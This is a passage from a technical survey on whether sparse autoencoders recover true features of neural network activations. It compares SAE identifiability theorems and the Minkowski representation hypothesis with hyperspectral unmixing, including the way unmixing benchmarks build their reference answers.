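Nelson and colleagues prove that codes can be ambiguous by constructing a deliberately flawed dictionary. In two dimensions, it could contain the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms and also about 0.75 times the sum of the other two. Both codes have two active atoms and no error, and they share no atoms. For larger numbers of active atoms, the construction puts the whole dictionary in a subspace whose dimension equals the number of active atoms.

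The paper calls its result an impossibility theorem, but it shows only that bad dictionaries exist, not that training produces them. It does show that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes.

A standard way to exclude such dictionaries is the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for every sufficiently sparse code z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where δ is less than 1. Perpendicular atoms give δ = 0, and two atoms whose cosine is c give δ = |c|. Checking the property is impractical, since there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 atoms from 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore check only combinations that occur. Their approximate version takes the active atoms of any two observed tokens and requires the inequality to hold for every code that uses only those atoms.

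Their main theorem compares two SAEs trained on the same data. It guarantees that their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, apart from order and sign, if both SAEs meet these conditions:

- The approximate restricted isometry property holds.
- For every atom, some two tokens share that atom and no other.
- Codes with the same active atoms vary in every direction.
- The reconstruction error is small on every token.

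The second condition requires rich co-occurrence patterns. Hierarchies violate it, as they violate the scattered condition. For example, any two tokens that share "retriever" also share "dog". After publication, the researchers translated the proof into the proof-checking language Lean, found that the third condition was too weak, and corrected it.

The error condition is strict. In the best case, when the atoms are perpendicular, the error can be at most ζ/(24√k), where k is the number of active atoms and ζ measures how varied the codes are. For activations of length 1, ζ can't exceed 1. With 40 active atoms, the error must then be below 0.007 on every token, and lower still if the atoms aren't perpendicular.

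The theorem is about when SAEs agree with each other, and Nelson and colleagues don't claim it shows that the SAEs are correct. But the proof doesn't depend on where either dictionary came from, so one of the two could be the set of true features. If the true features met the same conditions, with the same number of atoms and the same k, every SAE that met them would have to match the true features, but researchers can't check those conditions for features they don't know.

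### Recovery when features rarely overlap

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly studies whether an SAE recovers the true features. In its model, features are independent and nonnegative, and each is zero with probability S. The SAE has no offset or sparsity penalty and uses the same matrix to encode and decode.

If each feature is off on a fraction S of tokens and no two true feature vectors have a positive cosine, then as S approaches 1, the true vectors provably become an optimal dictionary and the SAE returns the true strengths. In this limit, almost every token with any active feature has exactly one, so nearly all the informative data are pure samples. When a layer has many features, S must be very close to 1 for this to happen. For example, if a layer has 16,000 features and each is off on 99.9% of tokens, an average token still has 16 active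 features.

The requirement on cosines also limits the size of the dictionary. As Dorrell notes, at most 2m vectors in m dimensions can satisfy it, or 1,536 in a layer with 768 dimensions. Many SAEs have far more atoms than that.

Cui and colleagues give two examples of SAEs failing to recover the true features outside the limit. In the first, two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, so the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. No other method could do better from that activation alone, because both pairs of strengths produce it.

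In the second example, three features point 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so the activation is the same as for strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. The mixing loses some information, but the encoder loses more, since it would miss the second feature even if the true strengths were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

Cui and colleagues also state that the optimum is unique when the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features, but this can't be true in general. If four features lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a dictionary with all four atoms rotated 45 degrees from the features also reconstructs every activation perfectly. For example, it rebuilds (1, 0) from (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) with codes of 0.71 each. Without a penalty or a limit on active atoms, both dictionaries minimize the objective. A limit of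 one active atom would exclude the rotated dictionary.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several features per token but restrict which ones can occur together. Their main conditions for n features are:

- Each token has at most a fixed, small number of active features.
- Each feature has a substantial average strength when it is present.
- Among the tokens that contain one feature, the share that also contain any other given feature is far below 1/√n.
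- The feature vectors are nearly perpendicular.

Under the third condition, averaging the tokens that contain a feature dilutes all the others. Of the tokens that contain one feature, the share that also contain a given second feature is limited to 1/√n, or 1.6% for 4,096 features. If features were independent and 32 were active per token, this share would be 0.8%, half the limit. Real features on the same topic would often exceed the limit, and "dog" is present every time "retriever" is.

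Chen and colleagues prove that the features are then nearly identifiable among all exact factorizations that meet the same conditions. Their definition of identifiability is looser than the usual one because it allows a feature to be split into several atoms, as long as a nonnegative combination of those atoms gives back the original feature.

They also prove that a training procedure finds the features, which is rare among SAE proofs. The procedure adjusts each neuron's bias to control how often the neuron fires, but the proof covers a simplified version with fixed biases, randomly drawn feature vectors and neurons that don't influence one another. Some neurons start, by chance, slightly aligned with a feature, and training strengthens the alignment.

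A network must be very wide to have a suitable neuron for every feature. If each neuron fires on 1% of tokens and every token has s equally strong features, the network needs about 100ˢ neurons per feature, which is a million for s = 3 and 10⁶⁴ for s = 32. In simulations with s = 3, three or fewer neurons per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between neurons. Once one neuron has learned a feature, they argue, training pushes the others toward it less strongly.

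In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to reconstruct activations from only its first atom, from its first two atoms, and so on, which gives the atoms a fixed order. They state that the global optimum is the true dictionary, ordered by how often its atoms occur, if codes have at most m active atoms and every set of 2m atoms is linearly independent (a condition on the dictionary's spark).

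Like the earlier spark theorems, this theorem needs enough varied samples. In the dog example, two different dictionaries fit the tokens exactly, even though the true atoms are independent.

### The geometry that an encoder assumes

The encoder also restricts what an SAE can recover. Dorrell cites a 2025 paper by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, *Projecting Assumptions*, which studies how an SAE's architecture determines the concepts it can extract. The encoder formulas show how this can happen.

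In an SAE with a ReLU encoder, which sets negative values to zero, an atom is active where a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its active region is one side of a plane. In a TopK SAE, an atom is active where its value is among the k largest. If the encoder has no separate thresholds, doubling an activation's distance from the offset doubles every value and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the region is a cone with its tip at the offset.

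With atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an offset of zero, a ReLU encoder with a threshold of 1 activates the first atom equally at (2, 0) and (2, 10), and leaves it off at (0.1, 0). A TopK encoder with k = 1 activates only the second atom at (2, 10) and only the first at (0.1, 0). Each architecture suits features whose regions have the same shape as the regions where its atoms are active. Neither can represent a feature confined to a bounded patch, or to a certain range of distances from the offset, with a single atom that is active only there.

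### How the conditions compare with those of unmixing

Each theorem has a close relative among the unmixing results, but the conclusions differ in strength.

| Source | Main condition | Nearest unmixing condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorrell | The other atoms vary enough while one is off | Scattered abundances | Every optimum passes, including wrong ones |
| Nelson and colleagues | Atoms used by any two tokens are nearly perpendicular, and co-occurrence is rich | Spark condition and varied absence | Two accurate SAEs nearly agree |
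| Cui and colleagues | Features almost never overlap and have no positive cosines | Pure samples | The true features are an optimum |
| Chen and colleagues | No pair occurs together often | Nearly pure samples, after averaging | The features are unique up to splitting |
| Wang and colleagues | Every set of 2m atoms is independent | Spark condition | The global optimum is the truth, given varied samples |

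Of these conditions, only the spark condition allows a strict hierarchy with separate atoms for the general and the specific feature, and it isn't sufficient by itself.

### What trained SAEs reach

Training can fail even on data that suit the theory. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 samples in 80 dimensions from 100 random atoms, with five active at a time, so the spark condition held. They matched each atom of a standard SAE to a true atom, and the average cosine between the pairs was only 0.479. Atoms from different runs were more similar to each other, at 0.572, which suggests that the runs shared some errors.

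The ordered SAE did much better, with a cosine similarity of 0.814 to the true atoms, but it also used a schedule that froze atoms one by one. In a second set of synthetic tests, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the baselines.

Some of the failure comes from the encoder. Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. The first allows negative codes. The second, which gives their "identifiable SAE", penalizes overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together. The third replaces the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps. They trained each version several times and measured the overlap between runs as the number of atoms active in both divided by the number active in either.

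| Model | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia-160M | Overlap, DINOv2 (an image model) | Squared error, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.166 |
| With negative codes | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.177 |
| Identifiable SAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.179 |
| Identifiable SAE with five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes made the codes almost perfectly stable. The data gave the first change an advantage because their true coefficients were negative as often as positive. The encoder was a bottleneck, since the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914 when a standard sparse-coding algorithm computed the codes from the dictionaries in the second row.

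The gains on real activations were smaller and inconsistent. For Pythia-160M, allowing negative codes helped most, but with negative codes allowed, the overlap penalty reduced stability. The five-step encoder had the lowest error on both real models but was less stable than the TopK baseline. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the remaining obstacle.

The theorem explains little of this pattern because its conditions don't hold. The inputs had length 1, so a squared error of 0.148 means a typical error of about 0.38, more than 50 times the limit of 0.007. The researchers measured the approximate isometry property only as an average over directions, but the theorem depends on the worst direction. For the identifiable SAE on Pythia-160M, the average squared deviation was 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected for 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions. Even with this average, a few combinations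 of atoms could still be almost linearly dependent.

Dorrell tested the local optimality condition on an SAE with 24,576 atoms, trained on layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small. On text like the training data, none of the 14 million pairs among the 3,700 most active atoms violated it, and neither did any of the larger sets Dorrell tried, which contained up to 100 atoms.

But the pairwise test is easy to pass. An atom that is on for 0.5% of tokens typically has a relative strength of 200 when it is on. If it is on once while the other atom is off, even at 1% of its typical strength, its relative strength reaches 2 and every angle passes. The test therefore detects only near-perfect nesting.

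Violations did appear on unfamiliar data. On French and German text, the atoms for foreign words within English text fired so often that some grammar atoms fired only alongside them. The same SAE had 146 violating pairs when applied to GPT-2's layer 4 and only three at layer 10, although its reconstruction at layer 10 was worse than predicting the average activation for every token.

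## When activations are sums of several convex mixtures

Unmixing treats an observation as one weighted average, while an SAE treats an activation as a sum of directions with nonnegative weights that can have any total. Transformers, the networks behind most language models and many image models, combine the two, because multi-head attention computes several weighted averages and adds them together. Based on this, Fel, Wang and colleagues propose in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) that a whole layer's activations are sums of convex mixtures.

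### From attention to a sum of hulls

The component is the attention layer, in which each token collects information from other tokens. The layer has several heads that work in parallel. To produce its output for one token, a head takes three steps:

1. It computes a score for every token it reads, using a query vector that depends on the receiving token.
2. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum. The weights are therefore positive and sum to one.
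3. It averages the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information to pass on, using these weights.

An attention head's output is a convex combination of value vectors, so it lies in their convex hull. Suppose a head attends to three tokens with value vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and gives them weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. Its output is (1, 1), which is inside the triangle whose corners are the three value vectors.

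The layer then multiplies each head's output by a matrix and adds the results. Like any linear map, the matrix moves the corners of the hull without changing the weights. The layer's output lies in the Minkowski sum of the resulting hulls, which is the set of all sums formed by taking one point from each hull. If a second head's hull is the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the output lies in the area that the triangle covers as it slides along that segment, a trapezoid with corners (0, 0), (6, 0), (2, 4) and (0, 4).

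Fel and colleagues prove that the output always lies in the Minkowski sum of the heads' hulls. To prove that outputs can fill the sum, they assume that a head can produce any list of scores, up to a constant added to all of them. DINOv2-B, the image model they study, doesn't meet this assumption because it has 261 tokens per image, so the scores would have to vary in 260 directions, but each head's query has only 64 dimensions. The assumption is stronger than necessary, though. Each head's hull also has at most 64 dimensions, so the outputs might still fill it.

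In practice, heads often concentrate on a few tokens. If one token's score is 10 higher than each of the other 260, the others together get about 1.2% of the weight, and the output lies very close to a corner of the hull.

A network trained to multiply numbers provides a limited example. According to *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), some of its attention heads attend to just the two digits they need. If such a head always splits its attention between them in the same proportion, each output is a vector for one digit plus a vector for the other, which gives 100 possible points. Plots of the outputs show this pattern. The example is limited because each digit contributes one of ten points, not a mixture of them, so the outputs don't fill the convex hulls.

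### What the rest of the network does to the hulls

The corners of a head's hull are the value vectors of the current input, so each image or text has its own hulls. A feature dictionary needs ingredients that stay the same across inputs, and the attention argument alone doesn't show that such ingredients exist.

After attention, the network adds the layer's output to the token's incoming vector in the residual stream. *ZeroS* (2026) writes a single head as the incoming vector plus a weighted sum of values. The addition shifts the hull by a different amount for each token, so even tokens from the same image don't share a polytope. By the end of DINOv2-B's 12 layers, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

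An MLP block's output also lies in a Minkowski sum. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and if its activation is bounded, its possible contributions lie on a line segment. But this is not very informative, because any sum of bounded terms lies in the Minkowski sum of the sets the terms come from.

MLPs also do not preserve the mixtures in their inputs. The ReLU function, which many MLPs use, sends (1, −1) to (1, 0) and (−1, 1) to (0, 1). It sends the midpoint of the two inputs, (0, 0), to (0, 0) rather than to the midpoint of the outputs, (0.5, 0.5).

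Normalization has a milder effect. Transformers regularly rescale each token's vector to a standard size. If the network rescales every mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) to length one, their midpoint moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.71, 0.71). The result still fits a conic model because it is a nonnegative combination of the two vectors, but it no longer fits a convex one because the weights sum to 1.41 instead of 1. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that these operations aren't affine in general, but add that many normalizations become affine once training ends and their statistics are fixed. This is true of batch normalization, but the LayerNorm and RMSNorm operations in transformers recompute the scale for every token even after training.

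### The Minkowski representation hypothesis

The Minkowski representation hypothesis extends the structure of a single attention layer to activations in general. It assumes a large, fixed set of archetypes, which the researchers divide into groups called tiles. Each tile's polytope is the convex hull of its archetypes. An activation is

x = Σ (over active tiles i) Σ (over archetypes j in tile i) zᵢⱼaⱼ

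where the weights in each active tile are nonnegative and sum to one, and only a few tiles are active at once. With a single tile, this is ordinary unmixing.

In the paper's example, the activation for a token from a picture of a rabbit is the sum of three mixtures. The first comes from a tile for animal categories and is mostly rabbit. The second comes from a tile for position, with archetypes such as left, centre and right. The third comes from a tile for depth, which ranges from foreground to background.

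In this model, a concept is a point, or a region around several points, instead of a direction. Fel and colleagues connect this with the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which a concept is a convex region, so anything between two members of a category also belongs to it. Another reason they expect landmarks is that DINOv2's training uses softmax to compare images and patches with two sets of about 128,000 learned prototypes.

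The model also changes how researchers should steer a network. Suppose the category tile is the triangle from the attention example, with fish at (0, 0), rabbit at (4, 0) and dog at (0, 4). Moving a token whose category part is (1, 1) to the rabbit archetype requires adding (3, −1), while moving a pure dog token there requires adding (4, −4), so no fixed direction works for both. Adding twice (3, −1) to (1, 1) gives (7, −1), which would be 175% rabbit, −25% dog and −50% fish.

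Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with SAE features often stops helping or becomes harmful as its strength increases. The same would happen under any model in which normal activations occupy a limited region, so the effect is weak evidence for this model. Steering towards an archetype also requires knowing the tile's current contribution, which researchers can't observe separately in the sum.

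The formal definition describes the whole activation space as the sum of all the tiles, but lets each activation use only a few. These conditions can conflict if the unused tiles' polytopes don't contain zero. The accompanying text suggests a better reading, in which each combination of active tiles has its own Minkowski sum and the activation space is the union of these sums.

### Evidence from DINOv2

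Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on last-layer activations of DINOv2-B for images from the ImageNet validation set. They call the results preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns.

One test measures how far two kinds of path between tokens stray from the data. Straight lines quickly left the data, while shortest paths through a graph linking each token to its nearest neighbours stayed close. Fel and colleagues interpret this as support for a Minkowski sum, but a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The straight-line result is therefore evidence against a single, evenly filled sum, though it could fit a union of sums or a sum that the tokens fill unevenly. The graph paths are weaker evidence because they run from one data point to the next and can hardly stray far.

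Another test compares archetypal analysis, which rebuilds each token as a convex mixture of archetypes, with an SAE. The SAE has 32,000 atoms, uses eight per token and explains over 88% of the variance in the activations. Archetypal analysis had a lower error with as few as 10 archetypes per image. Fel and colleagues find this striking because archetypal analysis constrains its atoms and weights much more tightly than the SAE does.

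The comparison is unfair because archetypal analysis uses a new dictionary for each image. Ten archetypes in 768 dimensions are 7,680 numbers, all fitted to that image's tokens. The SAE's dictionary has 24.6 million numbers, but it is shared across the 1.4 million training images, which is about 18 numbers per image. Fitting all those images separately would produce 14 million archetypes, without showing whether the "rabbit" archetype in one image matches the one in another.

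Low dimensionality may explain much of the result. Mixtures of 10 archetypes lie in an affine subspace of at most nine dimensions, and principal component analysis finds the subspace of that dimension with the smallest squared error. Nine principal components per image would therefore fit at least as well, without requiring convexity. Fel and colleagues found that a few components capture most of the variation among an image's tokens. A stronger test of the hypothesis would learn archetypes from some images and fit only the weights on others. Archetypal analysis also models each activation as a single convex mixture, so its success isn't evidence that activations are sums of several.

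The remaining test concerns the tiles. Fel and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of archetypes was active together, then clustered the archetypes and reordered the matrix of these values by cluster. The reordered matrix had bright blocks along its diagonal, which they interpret as tiles.

Whether tiles should produce bright blocks depends on how often they are active. Suppose each tile has three archetypes and its weights are spread evenly over a triangle. When a tile is active, the product of two of its weights averages 1/12. For weights from two independent tiles that are both active, the average is 1/9. The average within a tile is lower because a larger share for one archetype leaves less for the others. So if every tile were always active, the blocks would be darker than their surroundings. If tiles switch on independently and equally often, the blocks are brighter only when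 each tile is active on fewer than three quarters of the tokens. Every image patch would presumably need a position tile, so that tile would be active too often to meet this condition.

Bright blocks could also come from separate groups of tokens, such as object and background, even if no tiles are added together. Clustering would make even random variation look somewhat block-like, so the test needs a null control, such as the same procedure on shuffled weights. In contrast, the co-activation matrix of the SAE's codes for DINOv2 showed little sign of separate groups, although it did differ from random and shuffled versions.

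### One hexagon, two decompositions

Even if the hypothesis is true, knowing the full shape of the activation space may not be enough to find the tiles, because Fel and colleagues state that a Minkowski sum can generally be split into parts in more than one way.

A regular hexagon shows the problem. Let its centre be at the origin and its corners one unit away, starting at (1, 0). It is the sum of either of these collections:

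- three segments of length one, centred on the origin, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees
- a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), and its reflection through the origin, with corners (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (−0.5, −0.87)

Both collections contain six archetypes. With the segments, an activation encodes three separate scales, such as brightness, size and distance. With the triangles, it encodes two choices among three categories. An activation at (1, 0) could mean that all three scales are at an extreme, or that each choice is at a particular corner of its triangle. Mathematicians have long known such examples. Altmann, in *The versal Deformation of an isolated toric Gorenstein Singularity*, splits a stretched version of this hexagon in both ways.

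The general proof in *Into the Rabbit Hull* is less convincing than the hexagon example. It uses the support function, which measures how far a set extends in each direction. These distances add in a Minkowski sum. In the attention example, the triangle extends 4 to the right and the segment extends 2, so the trapezoid extends 6. The proof assumes that subtracting any smaller support function from a set's support function leaves the support function of another convex set, which is often false. For example, a triangle can't be the sum of a segment and another convex set, because it would then need two parallel sides.

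The paper's example is a rectangle, which has infinitely many decompositions because each side can be split into shorter parallel segments. But every decomposition uses the same two directions, so a researcher would still find the correct axes.

### Shapes that do determine their parts

Some Minkowski sums can be split into indecomposable polytopes in only one way. A polytope is indecomposable if all its summands are shifted and rescaled copies of itself, as with segments, triangles and every other simplex. *Associahedra for finite type cluster algebras and minimal relations between g-vectors* (2019) explains that the possible summands of a polytope form a cone, whose edges are the indecomposable ones. The split is unique when this cone is simplicial, meaning it has as many edges as dimensions. Points in a simplex have unique weights for the same reason. The hexagon's split is not unique,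 because its cone has four dimensions but five edges, one for each of three segments and two triangles.

*Minkowski summands of cubes* (2020) proves that the cone is simplicial for any product of simplices. Tiles form such a product if each is a simplex and they lie in independent subspaces. The hexagon's two triangles lie in the same plane, but if they were in separate planes of a four-dimensional space, the shape of their sum would determine both triangles, apart from shifts. *The graph of implicit edge dependencies for indecomposability and beyond* (2025) describes a large class of sums that also have unique decompositions, even though their parts lie in overlapping subspaces. A sum in this class can have as few dimensions as its largest part.

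Three tiles of 10 archetypes need at most 27 dimensions, and DINOv2-B's activation space has 768, so the archetypes could be identifiable for a single combination of active tiles. A complete dictionary may not fit, because 32,000 archetypes in tiles of 10 would need up to 28,800 dimensions. Researchers would first have to work out which tokens share the same active tiles.

Unmixing methods would also need data that clearly shows the shape. The sum of three independent tiles with 10 archetypes each has 1,000 corners. An activation reaches a corner only when all three tiles are pure at once, so pure samples are even rarer than in ordinary unmixing. A method that found all the corners would return 1,000 combinations, such as "rabbit, left, foreground", instead of the 30 archetypes.

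One ambiguity remains even when the split is unique. If two tiles are always active together, adding a vector to every archetype in one tile and subtracting it from every archetype in the other changes no activation. So the data determine the difference between "rabbit" and "dog", but not the absolute position of either.

### Information beyond the shape

The non-identifiability result concerns which activations are possible, but researchers also see how often each one occurs. In the hexagon example, suppose each segment contributes one of its endpoints and each triangle one of its corners, chosen independently and with equal probability. With three segments, two of the eight combinations land on the centre of the hexagon, compared with three of the nine combinations for two triangles. The centre therefore accounts for 25% of activations with segments and 33% with triangles.

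This test relies on the choices from different triangles being independent. If they can be correlated, they can reproduce the 25% exactly. Real concepts such as category, position and depth are likely to be correlated, since photographers tend to put animals in the centre and the foreground.

Sparsity is another source of information. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) covers sums of rays in which each input uses at most K atoms. The results assume that sparse codes remain well separated when the dictionary turns them into activations. They also assume that the inputs are rich, meaning that for every set of K atoms, the strengths vary too freely to lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Under these assumptions, any such dictionary that has fewer atoms and still describes every input exactly must use at least 2K atoms on some inputs. A dictionary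 with the same size and sparsity as the true one must be the true one.

They also trained SAEs of different sizes on the outputs of two text-embedding models. They report that about 70% of the features in the SAEs with roughly 4,000 atoms had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 atoms. This stability is encouraging, but different SAEs can make the same errors.

The uniqueness theorem doesn't cover the Minkowski hypothesis, because the theorem's richness condition forbids codes confined to a lower-dimensional subspace. If two tiles are active and the weights in each sum to one, the two totals are always equal, which confines the codes to such a subspace. This equality also causes the ambiguity about shifts.

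### Sums of curved pieces

Two studies from 2026 still treat an activation as a sum but don't require its parts to be convex. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) model an activation as a sum of points from a few low-dimensional curved surfaces, or manifolds. They show that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the days of the week in a loop. Unlike a filled polytope, a loop has an empty middle, so a straight line across it leaves the data. The interpolation result from DINOv2 therefore fits this model more naturally than the convex model it was meant to support.

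Bhalla and colleagues prove that a small group of SAE atoms can capture a manifold, but assume that the dictionary already contains atoms spanning the right subspace. In tests on artificial data, they also recovered the group of atoms for each manifold by fitting a statistical model to which atoms were active together. This is a version of the DINOv2 block test in which the correct groups are known.

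*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the groups into the dictionary. Its block-sparse featurizers represent each activation with a few blocks of atoms, and the coefficients within those blocks can take any value, including negative ones. The paper tests the method on sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres and single directions. The table shows how much of each shape's contribution the best-matching block or atom explained, where 1 is perfect.

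| Method | How it describes an activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | A sum of points from a few subspaces | 0.93–0.97 |
| TopK SAE | A sum of single directions | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | A weighted average of regions | 0.38 |
| The same regions, added instead of averaged | A sum of points from several regions | 0.88 |

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) models activations with a mixture of factor analyzers. This method assumes that each activation belongs to one region, and its weights express uncertainty about which one. It averages regions, so it can't reproduce a sum of them. Adding the regions instead removes most of the gap. But the test data were constructed as sums, so the scores don't show which description suits real networks. In the paper's experiments on two language models, the original method often steered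 behavior better than SAEs did.

On DINOv3, a newer image model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the most compact descriptions of activations. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average. If these blocks were simplex-shaped tiles, each would have about four archetypes. But the method finds only a block's subspace, and any rotation of the atoms within it works equally well. Finding archetypes would take a further step, such as fitting the smallest simplex that encloses the data in each block, and separate evidence that the block is a simplex and not a loop.

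Fel, Wang and colleagues instead propose using attention weights and activations from earlier layers. For one attention layer, this removes the ambiguity completely, because researchers can record every weight and value vector as the network runs and don't have to infer each head's contribution from the sum. *Contribution Weights* (2026) uses both kinds of information to analyse how much each token contributes to a layer's output. But this method splits the output by head and by source token, which need not match the split by concept. One head may carry both category and position, and several heads may together represent depth.

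## What happened when unmixing met real scenes

The recovery proofs for simplices assume a known number of materials, one fixed spectrum for each, and light that mixes linearly. Real scenes break all three assumptions to some degree. Surveyors can in principle check an answer by visiting the site, but the standard tests of unmixing rarely use site visits, so a good score is limited evidence that the answer is correct.

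### Measuring success

Researchers compare an estimated spectrum a with a reference spectrum b by the angle between them:

angle = arccos(a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖))

The angle doesn't depend on brightness, so sunlit and shaded grass count as the same material. But it can also miss real differences between materials. In the invented scene, the angle between soil at (50, 50) and water at (20, 20) is zero, so a method could swap them without penalty.

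Researchers usually measure abundance error as the root mean square difference between the estimated and reference shares. This error and the spectral angle can rank methods in opposite orders. *MiSiCNet* (Rasti, Koirala and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods on Apex, an image of roads, trees, roofs and water. A simple algorithm that selects pixels produced the spectra with the smallest average angle, 11.4°. A neural network that calculated abundances from those spectra had the largest abundance error, 28.7 percentage points. The paper explains that a spectrum with the right shape but the wrong brightness has a small angle but still distorts the abundances.

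### Where the reference answers come from

Many published scores use reference answers that researchers calculated from the images themselves. Zhu (2017), in *Hyperspectral Unmixing*, explains how to make them and supplies 18 references for 15 images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Decide which materials the scene contains.
2. Choose a spectrum for each, either from pixels that look pure or from a library of measured spectra.
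3. Hold the spectra fixed and calculate the abundances, by least squares or with an existing unmixing method.
4. Compare the result by eye with published figures and with the image, and try other settings if it looks wrong.

Zhu calculates the abundances because nobody can tell by looking whether a material covers 30% or 40% of a pixel. No step requires a visit to the site. Rasti and colleagues made the references for their three real scenes in a similar way using hand-picked spectra and least squares.

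Cuprite, an image of a mineral-rich area in Nevada, has the most independent reference of the well-known scenes, because its reference spectra come from the United States Geological Survey's library rather than from the image. But Zhu notes that researchers have counted 10, 12 or 14 minerals in the same part of the image, partly because it contains several variants of kaolinite with nearly identical spectra. Cuprite also has no abundance reference. A mineral map exists, but according to *Hyperspectral Unmixing Based on Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), researchers often use it only for illustration. Library spectra also differ from what an aircraft records through the atmosphere, so even a perfect method would not match them exactly. Of the five methods that Zhu tested on Cuprite, vertex component analysis, which assumes pure pixels, came closest, with an average angle of 5.7° from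 the reference spectra, while the others were between 6.5° and 7.7°.

Urban, a 1995 image of Copperas Cove, Texas, has three references, with four, five and six materials. The five-material version splits "asphalt road" into asphalt and soil. The six-material version also splits the roofs into two groups, and Zhu labels the second "roof 2/shadow", although shadow isn't a material. *Polyhedral Unmixing* (2026), which compares a new method with eight others on Urban and two other standard scenes, lists "metal" in place of "roof 2/shadow".

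The table shows some of Zhu's results for Urban. The first two columns of numbers use the five-material reference, and all abundance errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Angle for soil | Abundance error for soil | Average abundance error with 4, 5 and 6 materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex component analysis | 61° | 27.9 | 28.0, 29.2, 26.4 |
| Nonnegative matrix factorization | 60° | 27.6 | 18.4, 26.4, 24.6 |
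| The same, with a sparsity penalty | 63° | 28.0 | 20.3, 20.5, 22.8 |
| The same, with a stronger sparsity penalty | 1.7° | 31.3 | 27.5, 28.7, 26.0 |
| The same, with similar abundances for similar pixels | 55° | 28.0 | 18.4, 28.1, 23.5 |

The method that recovered the soil spectrum almost perfectly had the least accurate soil abundances. The ranking also depends on whether the reference has four materials or five. The last method in the table has the lowest average abundance error with four, by a tiny margin, but only the third lowest with five.

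These errors are large. With five materials, assigning each a 20% share everywhere would give errors of 40 points on pure pixels and 24 points on pixels split evenly between two materials. The methods are also not independent, because Zhu started all four factorizations from the output of vertex component analysis, and three of them ended with soil errors close to that method's.

### Agreement with a convention

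References made from hand-picked pixels favour methods that assume pure pixels. Suppose again that the purest pixels in the invented scene are 80% one material and 10% each of the other two. A researcher following Zhu's procedure could pick those three pixels as the reference spectra, and least squares would fit the whole scene perfectly. Archetypal analysis returns the same three pixels, so it would get a perfect score. A method that recovered the true soil, grass and water would have an average angle of 4.7° from the reference spectra and an abundance error of 14 points on the purest pixels.

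How much this matters depends on the scene. Jasper Ridge is an image of water, trees, soil and road, with pixels about 20 metres wide. A lake fills many such pixels, but many roads are narrower than one pixel, so a "pure" road pixel may well include whatever lies beside the road.

Researchers disagree about whether these references are ground truth. *Polyhedral Unmixing* calls those for Jasper Ridge and Urban ground truths. The 2022 review of matrix factorization says that true abundance maps are unavailable and compares its results with a picture of the scene instead. *Hyperspectral Unmixing using a Structured Linear Mixing Model with Additive Spectral Variability* (Brezini, Deville and colleagues, 2026) also treats Jasper Ridge as a scene without ground truth.

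A low error on these scenes therefore shows that a method reproduces a careful analyst's interpretation. This is useful if the analyst is right, but several methods can agree with that interpretation and with one another because they share its assumptions. Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they score a dictionary against a list of concepts that people chose. A high score shows that the dictionary contains those concepts, but the network may divide its inputs differently.

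### An unknown number of materials

To count materials by the rank of the data, researchers have to separate real dimensions from noise. Virtual dimensionality, a common method that Zhu also recommends, compares the eigenvalues of the data as recorded with those of the data after subtracting the average pixel. In a direction that contains only noise, the two eigenvalues should be equal. The method counts one source for each pair that differs by more than chance would allow, given a false-alarm rate the user chooses.

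The count can be too high or too low. One material can add several dimensions if its spectrum changes across the scene, while a material whose spectrum is a mixture of the others, like gravel in the earlier example, adds none. A statistical test also can't determine whether asphalt and soil should count as one material or two.

Many autoencoders, including the one that Palsson and colleagues built in 2018, need the user to supply the number before training.

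The closest counterpart for activations is the width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which researchers also choose in advance. Counting dimensions helps even less here, because a layer with 768 dimensions can't have a rank above 768, however many features it represents. Training SAEs of several widths doesn't show how many features there are either, because features can keep splitting as the width increases.

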